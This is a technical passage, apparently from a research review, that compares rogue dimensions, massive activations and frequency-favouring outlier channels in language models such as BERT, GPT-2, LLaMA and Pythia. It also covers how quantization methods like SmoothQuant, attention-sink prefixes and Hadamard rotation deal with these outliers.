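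In a brief test that bears on the position theory, Kovaleva and colleagues also set selected weights of BERT's input vectors, including the position vectors, and of the normalization that follows to zero. The distortion in later layers remained. A trained BERT therefore does not need the position vectors to produce its outliers, though they could still have influenced where the outliers formed during training. Learned position vectors cannot be a general requirement, because XLNet lacks them but has the most extreme rogue dimension of the four models.

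### The first token in GPT-2

GPT-2 allows a closer test of whether rogue dimensions are massive activations, because Mingjie Sun and colleagues found its massive activations only at the first token. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11, the average cosine similarity between the first tokens of two sequences was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 between tokens at other positions.

A shared massive activation would produce just this result. *the curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows channel 447 in the smallest GPT-2, where it reaches about 3,000 at the first position. If the rest of the vector has a length of 100, any two first tokens have a similarity of at least

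(3,000² − 100²) / (3,000² + 100²) ≈ 0.998

The layers also match. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the first token's vector in this model is more than ten times longer than the others, except in early layers and the last layer.

RoBERTa shows a similar contrast, with similarities above 0.99 at the first position and 0.564 elsewhere. This is weaker evidence because RoBERTa normally receives the same start token at the beginning of every text, and two copies of one token should be similar anyway.

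Timkey and van Schijndel's appendix on Euclidean distance contains a further clue, which they did not pursue. In GPT-2's layers 3 to 10, removing the channel with the highest variance leaves an r² of about 0.99, but removing the top three leaves between 0.002 and 0.257. Three channels that spike together at the first token would explain this. About one random pair in 64 contains exactly one first token, and the distance between its two tokens would be enormous. These pairs would still stand out after one spike channel was removed, because the other two would remain, but not after all three were removed. In BERT's first eight layers, where normalization prevents a spike from persisting, removing three channels leaves an r² of at least 0.968. GPT-2's layer 11 does not fit this explanation, because its r² is still 0.974 after three channels are removed.

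*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* also examines three massive-activation channels. Zeroing the key weights that read these channels reduced average attention to the first token from 0.563 to 0.367, while zeroing the weights for three random channels changed nothing. Replacing the first position vector with the second cut the attention to 0.017, but erasing the first token's token embedding left it at 0.561. These results support Luo and colleagues' idea that position vectors give rise to extreme values for the first token of GPT-2, a model they did not study.

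However, the massive activations cannot account for GPT-2's high average similarity, because a random pair of tokens almost never consists of two first tokens. The top three channels supply 64% to 81% of the average similarity in layers 1 to 11, so they must be large at ordinary tokens too. The LessWrong post suggests how one channel could have both a massive activation at the first token and large values at ordinary tokens. The same feed-forward weights apply at every position, and they raise channel 447 to 3,000 at the first token and raise it much less at later tokens.

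This makes it likely that GPT-2's rogue dimensions and massive activations share channels, but confirming it would require matching channel numbers. Timkey and van Schijndel's tables give each channel's share but not its number. Kovaleva and colleagues' appendix lists outlier channels only for BERT-type models, and they used a larger version of GPT-2, whose channel numbering would not carry over.

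Even if the channels match, "massive activations" and "rogue dimensions" refer to different parts of them. Resetting the first token's three values to normal would remove the massive activations, but it would affect only one in 64 random pairs, so the average cosine similarity would stay nearly as high as before.

Measures based on variance can hide this distinction, because a few huge values can dominate them. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 8,000 in some channel and the rest are near zero. That channel's variance is about 630,000, while 1,500 other channels with a standard deviation of 5 have a combined variance of 37,500. The channel would account for 94% of the total variance but would add to the similarity of only one random pair of tokens in 10,000. *Model Internal Sleuthing* describes this kind of concentration in Qwen2.5-1.5B and the GPT-2 models, where one or two directions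 account for 50–90% of the variance in layers with very large activations. Models whose activations grow gradually need hundreds of directions.

### Embedding models

Search engines and similar systems compare texts with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Developers usually build these models by training a language model further on pairs of texts, so that related texts have high cosine similarity and unrelated texts have low cosine similarity. If rogue dimensions survived this training, they would affect a common use of cosine similarity.

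Parupudi compared 19 models, ten of them trained this way, by the share of total variance in the highest-variance channel. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Trained for similarity | Variance in top channel | Average similarity of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 41.1% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 15.0% | 0.572 |
| RoBERTa-base | no | 8.4% | 0.954 |
| Mistral-7B | no | 3.2% | 0.466 |
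| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 2.6% | 0.406 |
| BERT-base | no | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | yes | 0.5% | 0.415 |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.3% | 0.016 |
| E5-large | yes | 0.2% | 0.696 |

Nine of the ten trained embedding models have at most 0.5% of their variance in any one channel. On these models, no alternative to cosine similarity matched human judgments noticeably better. On the nine models with more than 1% of their variance in one channel, comparing the rank order of the channels instead of their values raised the correlation with human judgments by 0.053 on average. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from those same nine models raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely changed the alternatives' advantage. So this is still a problem mainly for people who take vectors directly from an ordinary language model.

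Training a model for similarity does not always remove a dominant channel. E5-Mistral and SFR-Embedding-Mistral both descend from Mistral-7B, where the top channel holds 3.2% of the variance. The top channel still holds 2.6% in E5-Mistral and 0.5% in SFR-Embedding-Mistral. Parupudi's 1% threshold also does not depend on the model's width. If variance were spread evenly over Mistral's 4,096 channels, each would hold about 0.02%, so even SFR-Embedding-Mistral's top channel holds around 20 times an even share.

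A share of variance also cannot reveal a large, constant channel. E5-large scores 0.2% by this measure, but its random pairs have an average similarity of 0.696. Either many channels with small nonzero averages or a single large constant could cause this. Splitting the similarity by channel, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, would show which. A constant would do little harm in a search engine, which only needs to rank results correctly, but it would mislead anyone who treats a score of 0.7 as a sign that texts are related.

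The dominant channels in Qwen2.5, Mistral and Pythia seem to be distinct from massive activations, although Parupudi calls the two the same phenomenon. For these models, the text's vector comes from its last token alone, so massive activations at the first token cannot enter it directly, and in most models the final layers cancel them anyway. One channel still holds between 3% and 15% of the variance in these models, so something other than a first-token spike must make that channel vary. None of the 19 models is newer than 2024, and it is unclear whether embedding models released since then have the same exceptions.

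## Final-layer dimensions that favour common words

The channels that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet have almost no effect on those models' predictions. Many newer models also have large channels in the last layer, but most of these models depend on them for their predictions. In the preprint *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco and colleagues studied such channels in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and linked the channels to a preference for common words.

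They took 50,000 passages of 101 words from Wikipedia, gave each model the first 100 words, and had it predict the first token of the next word. For each passage, they recorded the last-layer vector the model used for this prediction. A channel is an outlier dimension if its median value over the 50,000 passages is in the top 1% of all absolute values in the layer, which means it has extreme values for at least half of the passages.

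This test is relative, since every layer has a top 1% however small its values are. A channel must be in the top 1% in at least half of the contexts to qualify, so at most 2% of channels can qualify. In Pythia-12B, 36 of 5,120 channels (0.7%) do. The qualifying channels average between 9 and 29 standard deviations above the layer's mean magnitude, depending on the model.

The table shows the effect of setting all of a model's outlier dimensions to zero. The slope in the last column comes from a log-log plot of how often a model predicts each token against how common the token is. A steeper slope means a stronger preference for common tokens.

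| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Different tokens predicted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 | 1.35 → 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 | 1.23 → 1.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 | 1.26 → 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 | 1.24 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 | 1.22 → 0.95 |
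| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 | 1.34 → 1.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 | 1.30 → 1.26 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 | 1.27 → 1.72 |

Zeroing these channels lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points in the first five models, which then predicted a wider range of tokens and favoured common ones less. Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, though these controls were not matched for size.

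The team also did the reverse and zeroed every dimension except the outliers. Pythia then predicted "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 contexts and "a" in another 5,015. It was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when the team kept 36 random dimensions instead. "The" or "a" is the right answer in 7.5% of the contexts, so a model can get some answers right just by guessing common words.

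### A nearly constant addition to the scores

To predict a token, a model multiplies its final vector c by an output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights u for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token t is

score(t) = c₁uₜ₁ + c₂uₜ₂ + c₃uₜ₃ + …

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the score is a sum over channels, Macocco and colleagues could separate the contribution of the outlier dimensions from the rest. In Pythia, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of a word like "the", roughly as much as the other 5,084 channels together. An extra 5 multiplies a token's odds against an unaffected token by e⁵, or about 150.

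The outlier dimensions add about the same amount to the score of "the" even when "the" would be wrong. In contexts where Pythia predicts "States", they add about 5 to the score of "the" and only a little to that of "States". Pythia still predicts "States" because the other dimensions favour it by a larger margin. The team found no sign that the outlier dimensions lower the scores of common words in such contexts, which it had considered possible. In OLMo-2, the outlier dimensions lower the scores of all the tokens examined, but lower those of common words less. This also favours common words, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

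The contribution is not perfectly constant, since the values of many outlier dimensions correlate with how common the predicted token is. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured how a model's reliance on word frequency changes with context. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, they found a direction d for which softmax(Wd), where W is the output matrix, approximates the frequencies of tokens in a large body of text. Splitting the final vector into λd and a perpendicular remainder gives

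P(t | context) ∝ frequency(t)^λ × L(t)

where L(t) is the contribution of the remainder. At λ = 0 the frequency term disappears, and at negative values it counts against common words.

On average, λ is high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and quickly falls to a plateau. It jumps back up if the passage switches to another article. Every context in the study by Macocco and colleagues had 100 words of coherent text. λ may have mostly levelled off by then, so a nearly constant contribution in those contexts is compatible with large changes earlier in a text.

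Outlier dimensions probably carry part of the direction that favours common words in models like Pythia, but how much is unknown. The direction can also be spread over thousands of ordinary channels. Liu and colleagues found it in Gemma 3, while the outlier dimensions of Gemma-2-9B add almost nothing to the scores of common words.

### Three models that differ

In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, which explains why zeroing those dimensions has so little effect. These are the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end. That may be a coincidence, but checking more models would be easy.

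The channels could still have a use that this ablation cannot detect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward block that lengthen the final vector in directions that the output matrix almost ignores. Normalization then shrinks the rest of the vector, so the model becomes less confident but ranks the tokens almost as before. Macocco and colleagues apparently zeroed channels after the final normalization, which cannot undo a channel's effect on the normalization. This order seems likely because a model left with only a few random channels gave nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, whereas normalizing afterwards would have enlarged those channels.

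Removing the outlier dimensions from Stable-12B had the opposite effect to that in most models. It made the model predict far fewer different tokens and favour common ones more. With only the outlier dimensions left, the median probability of the correct token was below one in a trillion, compared with about one in 90,000 with only random dimensions left. So the outlier dimensions seem to lower the scores of correct tokens, many of which are common.

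### Where the values come from

Macocco and colleagues looked in the last layer's down-projection and the final normalization for the source of the large values. They split the down-projection into its main directions (singular vectors) and marked every channel more than three standard deviations from the mean. In Pythia's second direction, 25 of the 43 marked channels were outlier dimensions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Outlier dimensions also made up 16 of the 52 extreme entries in the normalization's learned scale and 20 of the 39 in its bias. In Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B, only the down-projection showed a clear link, while in Stable-12B the learned scale was most important. The team measured these overlaps but did not change the parameters to see whether the outliers disappeared.

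Saved versions of Pythia-12B from during training show when the channels appear.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Also present at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500, Pythia-12B already predicted words such as "the", "that" and "and" too often, although it had only one outlier dimension. The preference for common words therefore came before the other outlier dimensions. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that smaller Pythia models learn most of the frequency direction within a few hundred steps. By step 4,000, Pythia-12B had as many outlier dimensions as at the end of training, but they were mostly different channels from the final ones, and removing them worsened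 performance by only 0.4 points.

### Why they are not massive activations

Outlier dimensions are less extreme and more numerous than massive activations, and they are large for most inputs rather than only at a few tokens. Macocco and colleagues measured them at the last token of each passage, usually an ordinary word in mid-sentence, so a channel that is enormous only at the first token would not qualify.

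For the same reason, one of their arguments is weaker than it looks. They applied a published test for massive activations to the last layer and found none. If they used the same vectors for this, the test could not have found a massive activation at the first token. The cancellation that Shangwen Sun and colleagues found in late blocks is better evidence, although Gemma-7B is an exception.

Another difference is that most outlier dimensions of the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers. Part of this difference may come from where the team measured, since the last-layer values include the final normalization and its learned scale, while the earlier-layer values probably come straight from the residual stream. But some of these dimensions become outliers a few layers before the end, which the final normalization cannot explain.

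Massive activations and last-layer outlier dimensions also affect the output by different routes. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the feed-forward output that creates LLaMA3 8B's massive activations eliminated its attention sinks at every depth. Massive activations thus influence predictions through attention in later layers, while last-layer outlier dimensions feed directly into the scores. The same channel could still do both at different depths, and Macocco and colleagues' counts cannot rule this out.

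### Opposite effects on common words

Removing last-layer outlier dimensions makes most models less likely to predict common words, but deleting a super weight makes common words more likely. Apple, where most of the super-weight team worked, says in its summary of the research that the massive activation steers the model away from these words. However, the experiment deleted the weight, and losing the activation accounts for less than half of the resulting drop in accuracy. To test Apple's explanation directly, one could restore the activation after deleting the weight and check whether common words become less likely again.

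BERT also favours common words after losing outlier channels. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) zeroed channels 308 and 381, which Kovaleva and colleagues had identified, in every layer of BERT-base. Across 200,000 sentences with some tokens hidden, the altered model predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often than the intact model did. RoBERTa behaved similarly.

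Puccetti and colleagues also found that the values in these channels track the frequency of the token being read. The correlations in the newer models involve the token being predicted instead. In BERT, channel 381 tracks frequency most closely in the middle layers, and zeroing it does the most harm in layers 4 to 6. Channel 308 tracks frequency in the early layers, but zeroing it harms word prediction most in the late layers.

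Researchers trained three smaller BERT models to test whether word frequency causes the outliers. The first was trained on ordinary text, and removing its most damaging outlier lowered accuracy on a reasoning test from 79.6% to 66.9%. For the second, they replaced about half of the occurrences of common tokens in the training text with rare ones, and the same kind of removal lowered accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%. The replacements also made the text partly nonsense, so this model may have relied less on outliers because it learned less.

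The third model received about a tenth as many separator tokens, which mark the ends of sentences and are among the most common tokens. Removing its outlier did even more harm, lowering accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that frequent separators contribute to the problem. Puccetti and colleagues also found damaging outlier channels in an image model, which has no words, so word frequency cannot be the only cause.

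The opposite effects on common words could mean that the mechanisms differ, but they could also come from differences in the type of model or the layer where researchers intervened. Deleting a super weight or zeroing a channel in every layer disrupts the model's processing of the context, which may make it fall back on common words. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a text, an undamaged Llama-3.2-1B kept relying heavily on word frequency throughout. Zeroing channels after the last layer leaves the processing of context intact and removes only their contribution to the scores.

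Model type seems to matter less. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed the bias vector that BERT and GPT-2 add just before the output matrix. Both models then gave common words lower probabilities and rare words higher ones. The gap between the models' average predictions and actual word frequencies, measured as KL divergence (zero if they match), rose from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base and from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2. In the largest GPT-2 it rose only to 0.17.

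An intervention at the very end of BERT shifts its predictions in the same direction as Pythia's. The comparison with outlier dimensions is not exact, because the bias vector covers all channels and BERT has an extra feed-forward step between its last layer and this bias. A closer test would be to zero channels 308 and 381 in BERT's last layer alone and count the common words it predicts.

A component's layer does not completely determine whether it favours common words. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons" in the last feed-forward block of Pythia-410M, which raise or lower each token's score according to how common it is. One of them lowers the scores of common tokens, apparently to correct the model's tendency to predict them too often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that these neurons and the outlier dimensions they studied may reflect the same mechanism. This is plausible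 because feed-forward neurons write to channels, but testing it would require checking whether the frequency neurons write mainly to the outlier dimensions.

The contrast with super weights is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms are separate. Their locations are stronger evidence, since most super weights are in early layers, while the parameters linked to outlier dimensions are in the last layer. Those last-layer parameters also raise activations in dozens of channels for most inputs.

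### Earlier reports of the same kind

Some channels described under other names may be outlier dimensions of this kind. The outlier features of Dettmers and colleagues are unlikely to be, because they measured the inputs to attention and feed-forward blocks, not the input to the output matrix. Kovaleva and colleagues required a channel to be unusual in at least half of the layers, which excludes channels that stand out only at the end.

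The rogue dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet fit the definition better, since they seem to be large at most tokens. But zeroing them hardly changed the models' predictions, which makes them more like the outlier dimensions of OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B than those of Pythia. Timkey and van Schijndel could have missed a combined effect, though, because they zeroed the dimensions one at a time, while Macocco and colleagues zeroed up to 38 together.

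Text embeddings provide another possible link with rogue dimensions. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, multiplied final-layer text vectors from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models by the output matrix. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly common ones with little connection to the text. The team traced this to the directions with the largest and smallest singular values of the output matrix. Removing these directions improved results on a standard set of embedding tasks by up to 14.1%. If a model adds a similar boost for common words to every vector, that addition could raise both the scores of common words and the average cosine similarity between vectors.

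The high-variance channels that Parupudi found in Qwen2.5, Mistral and Pythia are the most promising match for Macocco and colleagues' outlier dimensions. Both studies used the vector at the last token of each text, and Macocco and colleagues found between 28 and 38 outlier dimensions in models from the same three families. But a channel can have a high variance without a high median, so confirming the match would require comparing channel indices in the same model.

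## Outlier features and massive activations measured in the same model

In an invented example, a hidden state has 100 tokens and six channels, with the same values in every layer. Every entry is 0.2, except that channel A holds 8 at 75 of the tokens, including the first, and channel B holds 2,000 at the first token.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a value of at least 6 | 75% | 1% |
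| Outlier feature (needs 6%) | yes | no |
| Largest value, relative to the median | 40 times | 10,000 times |
| Massive activation (needs a value above 100 and about 1,000 times the median) | no | yes |
| Share of the average cosine similarity | 91% | 2% |

The definitions of outlier features and massive activations select different channels. Channel A would also count as a rogue dimension, because it supplies 99.7% of the similarity between two later tokens that both carry it. Their vectors each have a squared length of 8² + 5 × 0.2² = 64.2, and A contributes 64 of that.

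Because of B, the first tokens of two different texts would have a similarity above 0.999 even if their other entries differed, as long as none of those entries exceeded 8. The similarity between the first token and a later token that carries A is only 0.03. It is 0.41 for the 25 tokens without A, but only because the grid has so few channels. With 4,096 channels, it would be about 0.02.

The grid leaves out normalization, which would keep every entry of a six-channel copy below 6 before the learned scale is applied. It also doesn't show where the 8s and the 2,000 came from, so one mechanism could have produced both.

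### The overlap test

Mingjie Sun and colleagues looked for outlier features and massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, using 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. They counted a channel as an outlier feature if it met the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues in more than 90 of the sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these channels had massive activations.

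Massive activations are too few to make a channel qualify on their own. The threshold is six percent of 4,096 tokens, or about 246, and in these models only one or two tokens in a text have massive activations. Channel 1415 or 2533 of the 7B model would have needed more than 240 other large values to qualify. The test therefore shows that these channels are not also large at enough ordinary tokens, which nobody could have assumed beforehand.

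The test doesn't show whether massive activations and outlier features share a cause. Two channels chosen at random from 4,096 would miss all 10 outlier features more than 99% of the time, so we would expect no overlap even if the two sets were unrelated. A single mechanism would also produce no overlap if it wrote its constants to one set of channels and its widespread large values to another.

The team studies the residual stream unless they state otherwise. The 2022 definition mostly applies at the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks, so repeating the test there would show whether the lists of 10 and 25 channels change.

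Outlier features and massive activations occupy different channels in LLaMA2, but not in every model. Qiu and colleagues found that channel 1423 in Qwen3-235B has large values for most tokens and a massive activation at the first token.

Most later work on quantization distinguishes the two kinds, under various names. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) uses "channel-wise" and "token-wise" outliers. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DuQuant*, call them "normal" and "massive" outliers and show both in a single layer of LLaMA2-7B. At the input to the attention keys, a few channels are fairly large at every token. At the input to the down-projection, one value of about 1,400 stands out at one token. The model's super weight almost certainly multiplies this value to produce a massive activation in the hidden state. The value itself is inside the feed-forward block, so it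 is not a massive activation of the hidden state.

### The case for one system

An and colleagues argue that the extreme values in a language model belong to one connected system. They define an activation outlier as a value more than 1,000 times the mean magnitude of its grid, a weight outlier as a value more than 1,000 times the mean of its row, and an attention outlier as a token that receives more than 1,000 times the average attention.

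They then checked how often the kinds of outlier coincide. Weight outliers in the down-projection aligned with activation outliers in 100% of cases, both at the matrix's input and in the layer's output. The tokens with extreme inputs to the down-projection were always the tokens with extreme layer outputs. In 100 texts of 2,048 tokens, activation and attention outliers occurred at the same tokens in 95% of cases.

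In their account of LLaMA2-7B, large weights in the second layer's expanding matrices produce an extreme intermediate value, which the down-projection writes to channels 1415 and 2533. In the third layer, the affected tokens' queries and keys line up in dimensions 58 and 122, which raises their attention scores. Their value vectors are small, so these tokens receive a lot of attention but add little to the result. The last layers cancel the large activations step by step.

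The proposed explanation for why models learn these outliers starts with softmax. Some tokens, such as punctuation marks, need almost no information from their context. But softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a head can leave a token nearly unchanged only by putting the weight on tokens with small value vectors. That requires large differences between attention scores. Normalization limits the size of the inputs to attention, so the feed-forward blocks compensate by producing huge activations, and training enlarges the weights that produce them. On this view, the outliers act as a scaling factor that lets a head reduce its output depending on the context. An and colleagues tested this by training small models with an explicit scaling factor in attention, and the outliers did not form.

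The locations agree partly because of the arithmetic. A large down-projection output usually requires a large weight multiplied by a large input, so a perfect match between them is not surprising. The 95% match for attention is more informative, but the published threshold cannot have produced it. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average token receives a total of exactly one. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a token must receive nearly half of all attention in a head to reach a threshold of 1,000, and at most two tokens can. LLaMA2-7B usually has two tokens with massive activations. A 95% match would require almost every head to split nearly all its attention evenly between them, yet An and colleagues describe strengths that vary between 20% and 95%. They probably used a lower threshold for attention.

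A larger problem for the present comparison is that their definition leaves out outlier features almost entirely. Suppose a channel in a model with 4,096 channels has the same value v at every token, and the other channels average m. The channel's own values raise the mean, so v passes the test only if

v > 1,000 × (v + 4,095m) / 4,096, which means v > 1,323m

With ordinary values around 0.2, the channel would have to exceed about 265 at every token. The outlier features reported in 2022 had median values between 6 and 58, and channel A in the invented grid has a value of 8. An and colleagues cite Dettmers and colleagues for "activation outliers", but in LLaMA2-7B they measured massive activations, the weights that produce them and attention sinks.

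The 2026 survey of attention sinks by Su and colleagues adopts the same system under the name "outlier circuits". It identifies the weight outliers with super weights and the outliers in layer outputs with massive activations. It also cites work on BERT's outlier dimensions, which are whole channels, as supporting evidence, but no experiment in the survey connects them to massive activations in the same model. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the causal evidence is incomplete and that nobody has worked out how the parts of the system come to line up during training.

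### The case for separate origins

Raman and colleagues traced activations through individual operations and found that massive activations began inside a feed-forward block, while channel-wise outliers first appeared in large numbers at the first normalization.

Their figures for layer 2 of LLaMA-3.2-3B show how a massive activation develops. The normalized input to the feed-forward block contained nothing larger than 4.2. One expanding matrix then produced a value of 13.7 and the other −36.5. Their product is about −499, which matches the largest value the team found after multiplying the two expanded vectors. The next largest was −37. The down-projection turned the −499 into outputs of 328 and −303. When the team replaced the −499 with an ordinary value, the largest output fell to 24.

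They also removed the residual connections throughout LLaMA-13B. The large values disappeared from the middle layers and remained only in an early layer and near the end, with opposite signs. This agrees with the account in which one block writes the values, the residual stream carries them and a late block cancels them.

One source of whole-channel outliers was the normalization's learned scale, which added outlier channels even after the team removed any massive activations from the input. A second source was the matrix that computes the queries. About 1% of its rows produced outlier channels that were not in its input, although these rows had ordinary means and standard deviations. Replacing these rows with their averages raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-13B from 4.4 to 775, while replacing the same number of random rows left it at 4.4.

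Outlier channels are present from the first layer, before the massive activations appear, and they remain when the massive activations are removed from the input. This is good evidence that massive activations do not produce outlier channels in a finished model. Outlier channels could still contribute to massive activations. Shi and colleagues found that a large learned scale in certain channels helps start the massive activations at the first token of Qwen3-4B, so the same scale might contribute to both outlier features and massive activations. However, the channel that Mao and colleagues found to trigger the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B is not obviously an outlier feature, because its values at the ordinary tokens in their example were between −0.8 and 1.0.

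One result from Raman and colleagues is hard to accept. Replacing the extreme value before the down-projection with zero raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity only from 5.6 to 6.2, but zeroing the spikes in the down-projection's output raised it to more than a million, even though both interventions remove the same spike. The small effect of the first intervention also conflicts with the work of Yu and colleagues, who ruined several models by deleting the single weight that multiplies such a value. The table also lists the same perplexity, 1,301,562.25, under two different models, which suggests an error. The tracing of where the extreme values start does not depend on this result.

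The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An and colleagues mainly explain why training produces extreme values, whereas Raman and colleagues locate the operations that produce them when the model runs. One pressure during training could lead to outliers in two places. To test this, researchers would have to smooth the learned scale and look for the massive activations, or prevent the massive activations and count the outlier channels under the 2022 definition.

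### Which remedies repair which kind

People who compress models have tried many ways of handling large values, and each way suits a particular shape. Giving every token its own scale confines the damage from one cell to one row, but does nothing about a column that is large in every row. SmoothQuant does the opposite. It divides channel j of the activations by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor:

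λⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

With α = ½ and a largest weight of 1, the factor for channel A is √8, or 2.8. It reduces the channel's large values from 8 to 2.8 and raises its largest weight to 2.8, both of which are manageable. The factor for channel B is about 45. It leaves a value of 45 at the first token, raises the largest weight to 45 and shrinks the channel's other 99 entries from 0.2 to 0.004. Lin and colleagues saw the same problem in the down-projection of LLaMA2-7B, where SmoothQuant left a large activation and added new outliers to the weights.

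A prefix targets outliers that occur at particular tokens. In *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) place a few chosen tokens before every text and store their keys and values in advance. These tokens become the attention sinks, and the text's own tokens no longer develop massive activations. The team tested five models with weights and activations rounded to 8 bits, and two of them show a clear contrast.

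| WikiText-2 perplexity | LLaMA2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Not quantized | 5.47 | 10.86 |
| One fixed scale for the whole grid | 9,250 | 11.45 |
| Fixed scale with SmoothQuant | 15,440 | 10.85 |
| Fixed scale with a prefix | 5.98 | 11.00 |
| One scale per token | 5.47 | 11.20 |
| One scale per token with SmoothQuant | 5.49 | 10.86 |

Using a separate scale for each token fully repairs 8-bit LLaMA2-7B but only partly repairs OPT-6.7B. Adjusting the channels fully repairs OPT-6.7B and makes LLaMA2-7B worse. Most of the 8-bit error therefore probably comes from individual activation values in LLaMA2-7B and from whole channels in OPT-6.7B. This fits with Owen and colleagues' finding that OPT-6.7B does not need its massive activations, and with the more dispersed outliers that An and colleagues saw in that model.

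The prefix's partial success in OPT-6.7B is harder to interpret because Son and colleagues chose the prefix and also trained it, partly to improve the model's predictions. Together with SmoothQuant, it lowered OPT-6.7B's perplexity to 10.68, which is better than the unquantized model's, so some of the gain has nothing to do with outliers.

**Rotation.** A third approach multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix R and the weights by its inverse:

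XW = (XR)(R⁻¹W)

The layer computes the same result, but the rotation R spreads a large value in one channel into moderate values across all channels. R is often a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√n or −1/√n for n channels. Rotation works well on outliers that fill a whole column, but its effect on outliers in single cells depends on how extreme they are.

In *DFRot*, Xiang and Zhang (2024) separated the two effects within the same models. They rounded rotated activations to 4 bits and measured the error for each token. For ordinary tokens, Hadamard matrices and general random rotations reduced the error about equally. For tokens with massive activations, Hadamard matrices reduced the error only slightly, and general random rotations made it much larger.

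| LLaMA3-8B, 4 bits | General rotation | Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in 4 bits | 10.54 | 8.20 |
| Massive-activation tokens kept in 16 bits | 7.83 | 7.82 |

Keeping those few tokens, often fewer than one in a thousand, in 16 bits removed the difference between the rotations. Rotation can increase the rounding error on these tokens. After normalization, a spike token has two large entries and thousands that are close to zero, so rounding the small ones to zero loses very little. Rotation spreads the two large entries over every channel, and rounding then causes error in all of them.

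The problem is greatest at the input to the down-projection. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixQuant*, found that two of 2,048 tokens caused 94.7% of the 4-bit error in the output of Llama-2-7B's second layer. The mean squared error was 54.63 with no remedy, 7.88 with a Hadamard rotation and 0.04 with a prefix. The rotation cut the largest value from more than 1,500 to about 15, which is still far above the ordinary values of less than 0.1.

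In *SignRot* (2026), Gim, Kim and colleagues explain what goes wrong. If one channel holds a value M, a Hadamard rotation adds M/√n to about half of the channels and subtracts it from the other half. The values split into two clusters, with a gap in the middle, when

M² > the sum of the squares of all the other entries

For a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, M is 1,510 and n is 11,008, so the clusters sit near 14.4 and −14.4. Only 16 levels cover that range, and most of them fall in the empty gap between the clusters. The remedy flips the signs so that all the shifts point the same way, then subtracts the common shift when rounding. In LLaMA3-70B, it lowered perplexity from 6.16 to 5.88.

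*Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports that rotation increased the error in two down-projections with massive outliers. *SmoothRot* (2025) describes rotation as better than SmoothQuant for such values but combines the two, because rotation alone can amplify the error at 4 bits. Mengzhao Chen and colleagues measured the error at the end of the whole layer, which may explain some of the disagreement about whether rotation helps with massive values.

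They also added remedies one at a time in Llama-3-8B, which has a perplexity of 6.14 at full precision. Simple 4-bit rounding raised it to 1,282. Rotation lowered it to 25.0, a better search for scales lowered it to 11.7, and a prefix lowered it to 7.5. Rotation and the prefix each removed an error that the other would have left, so the model has both outlier features and massive activations.

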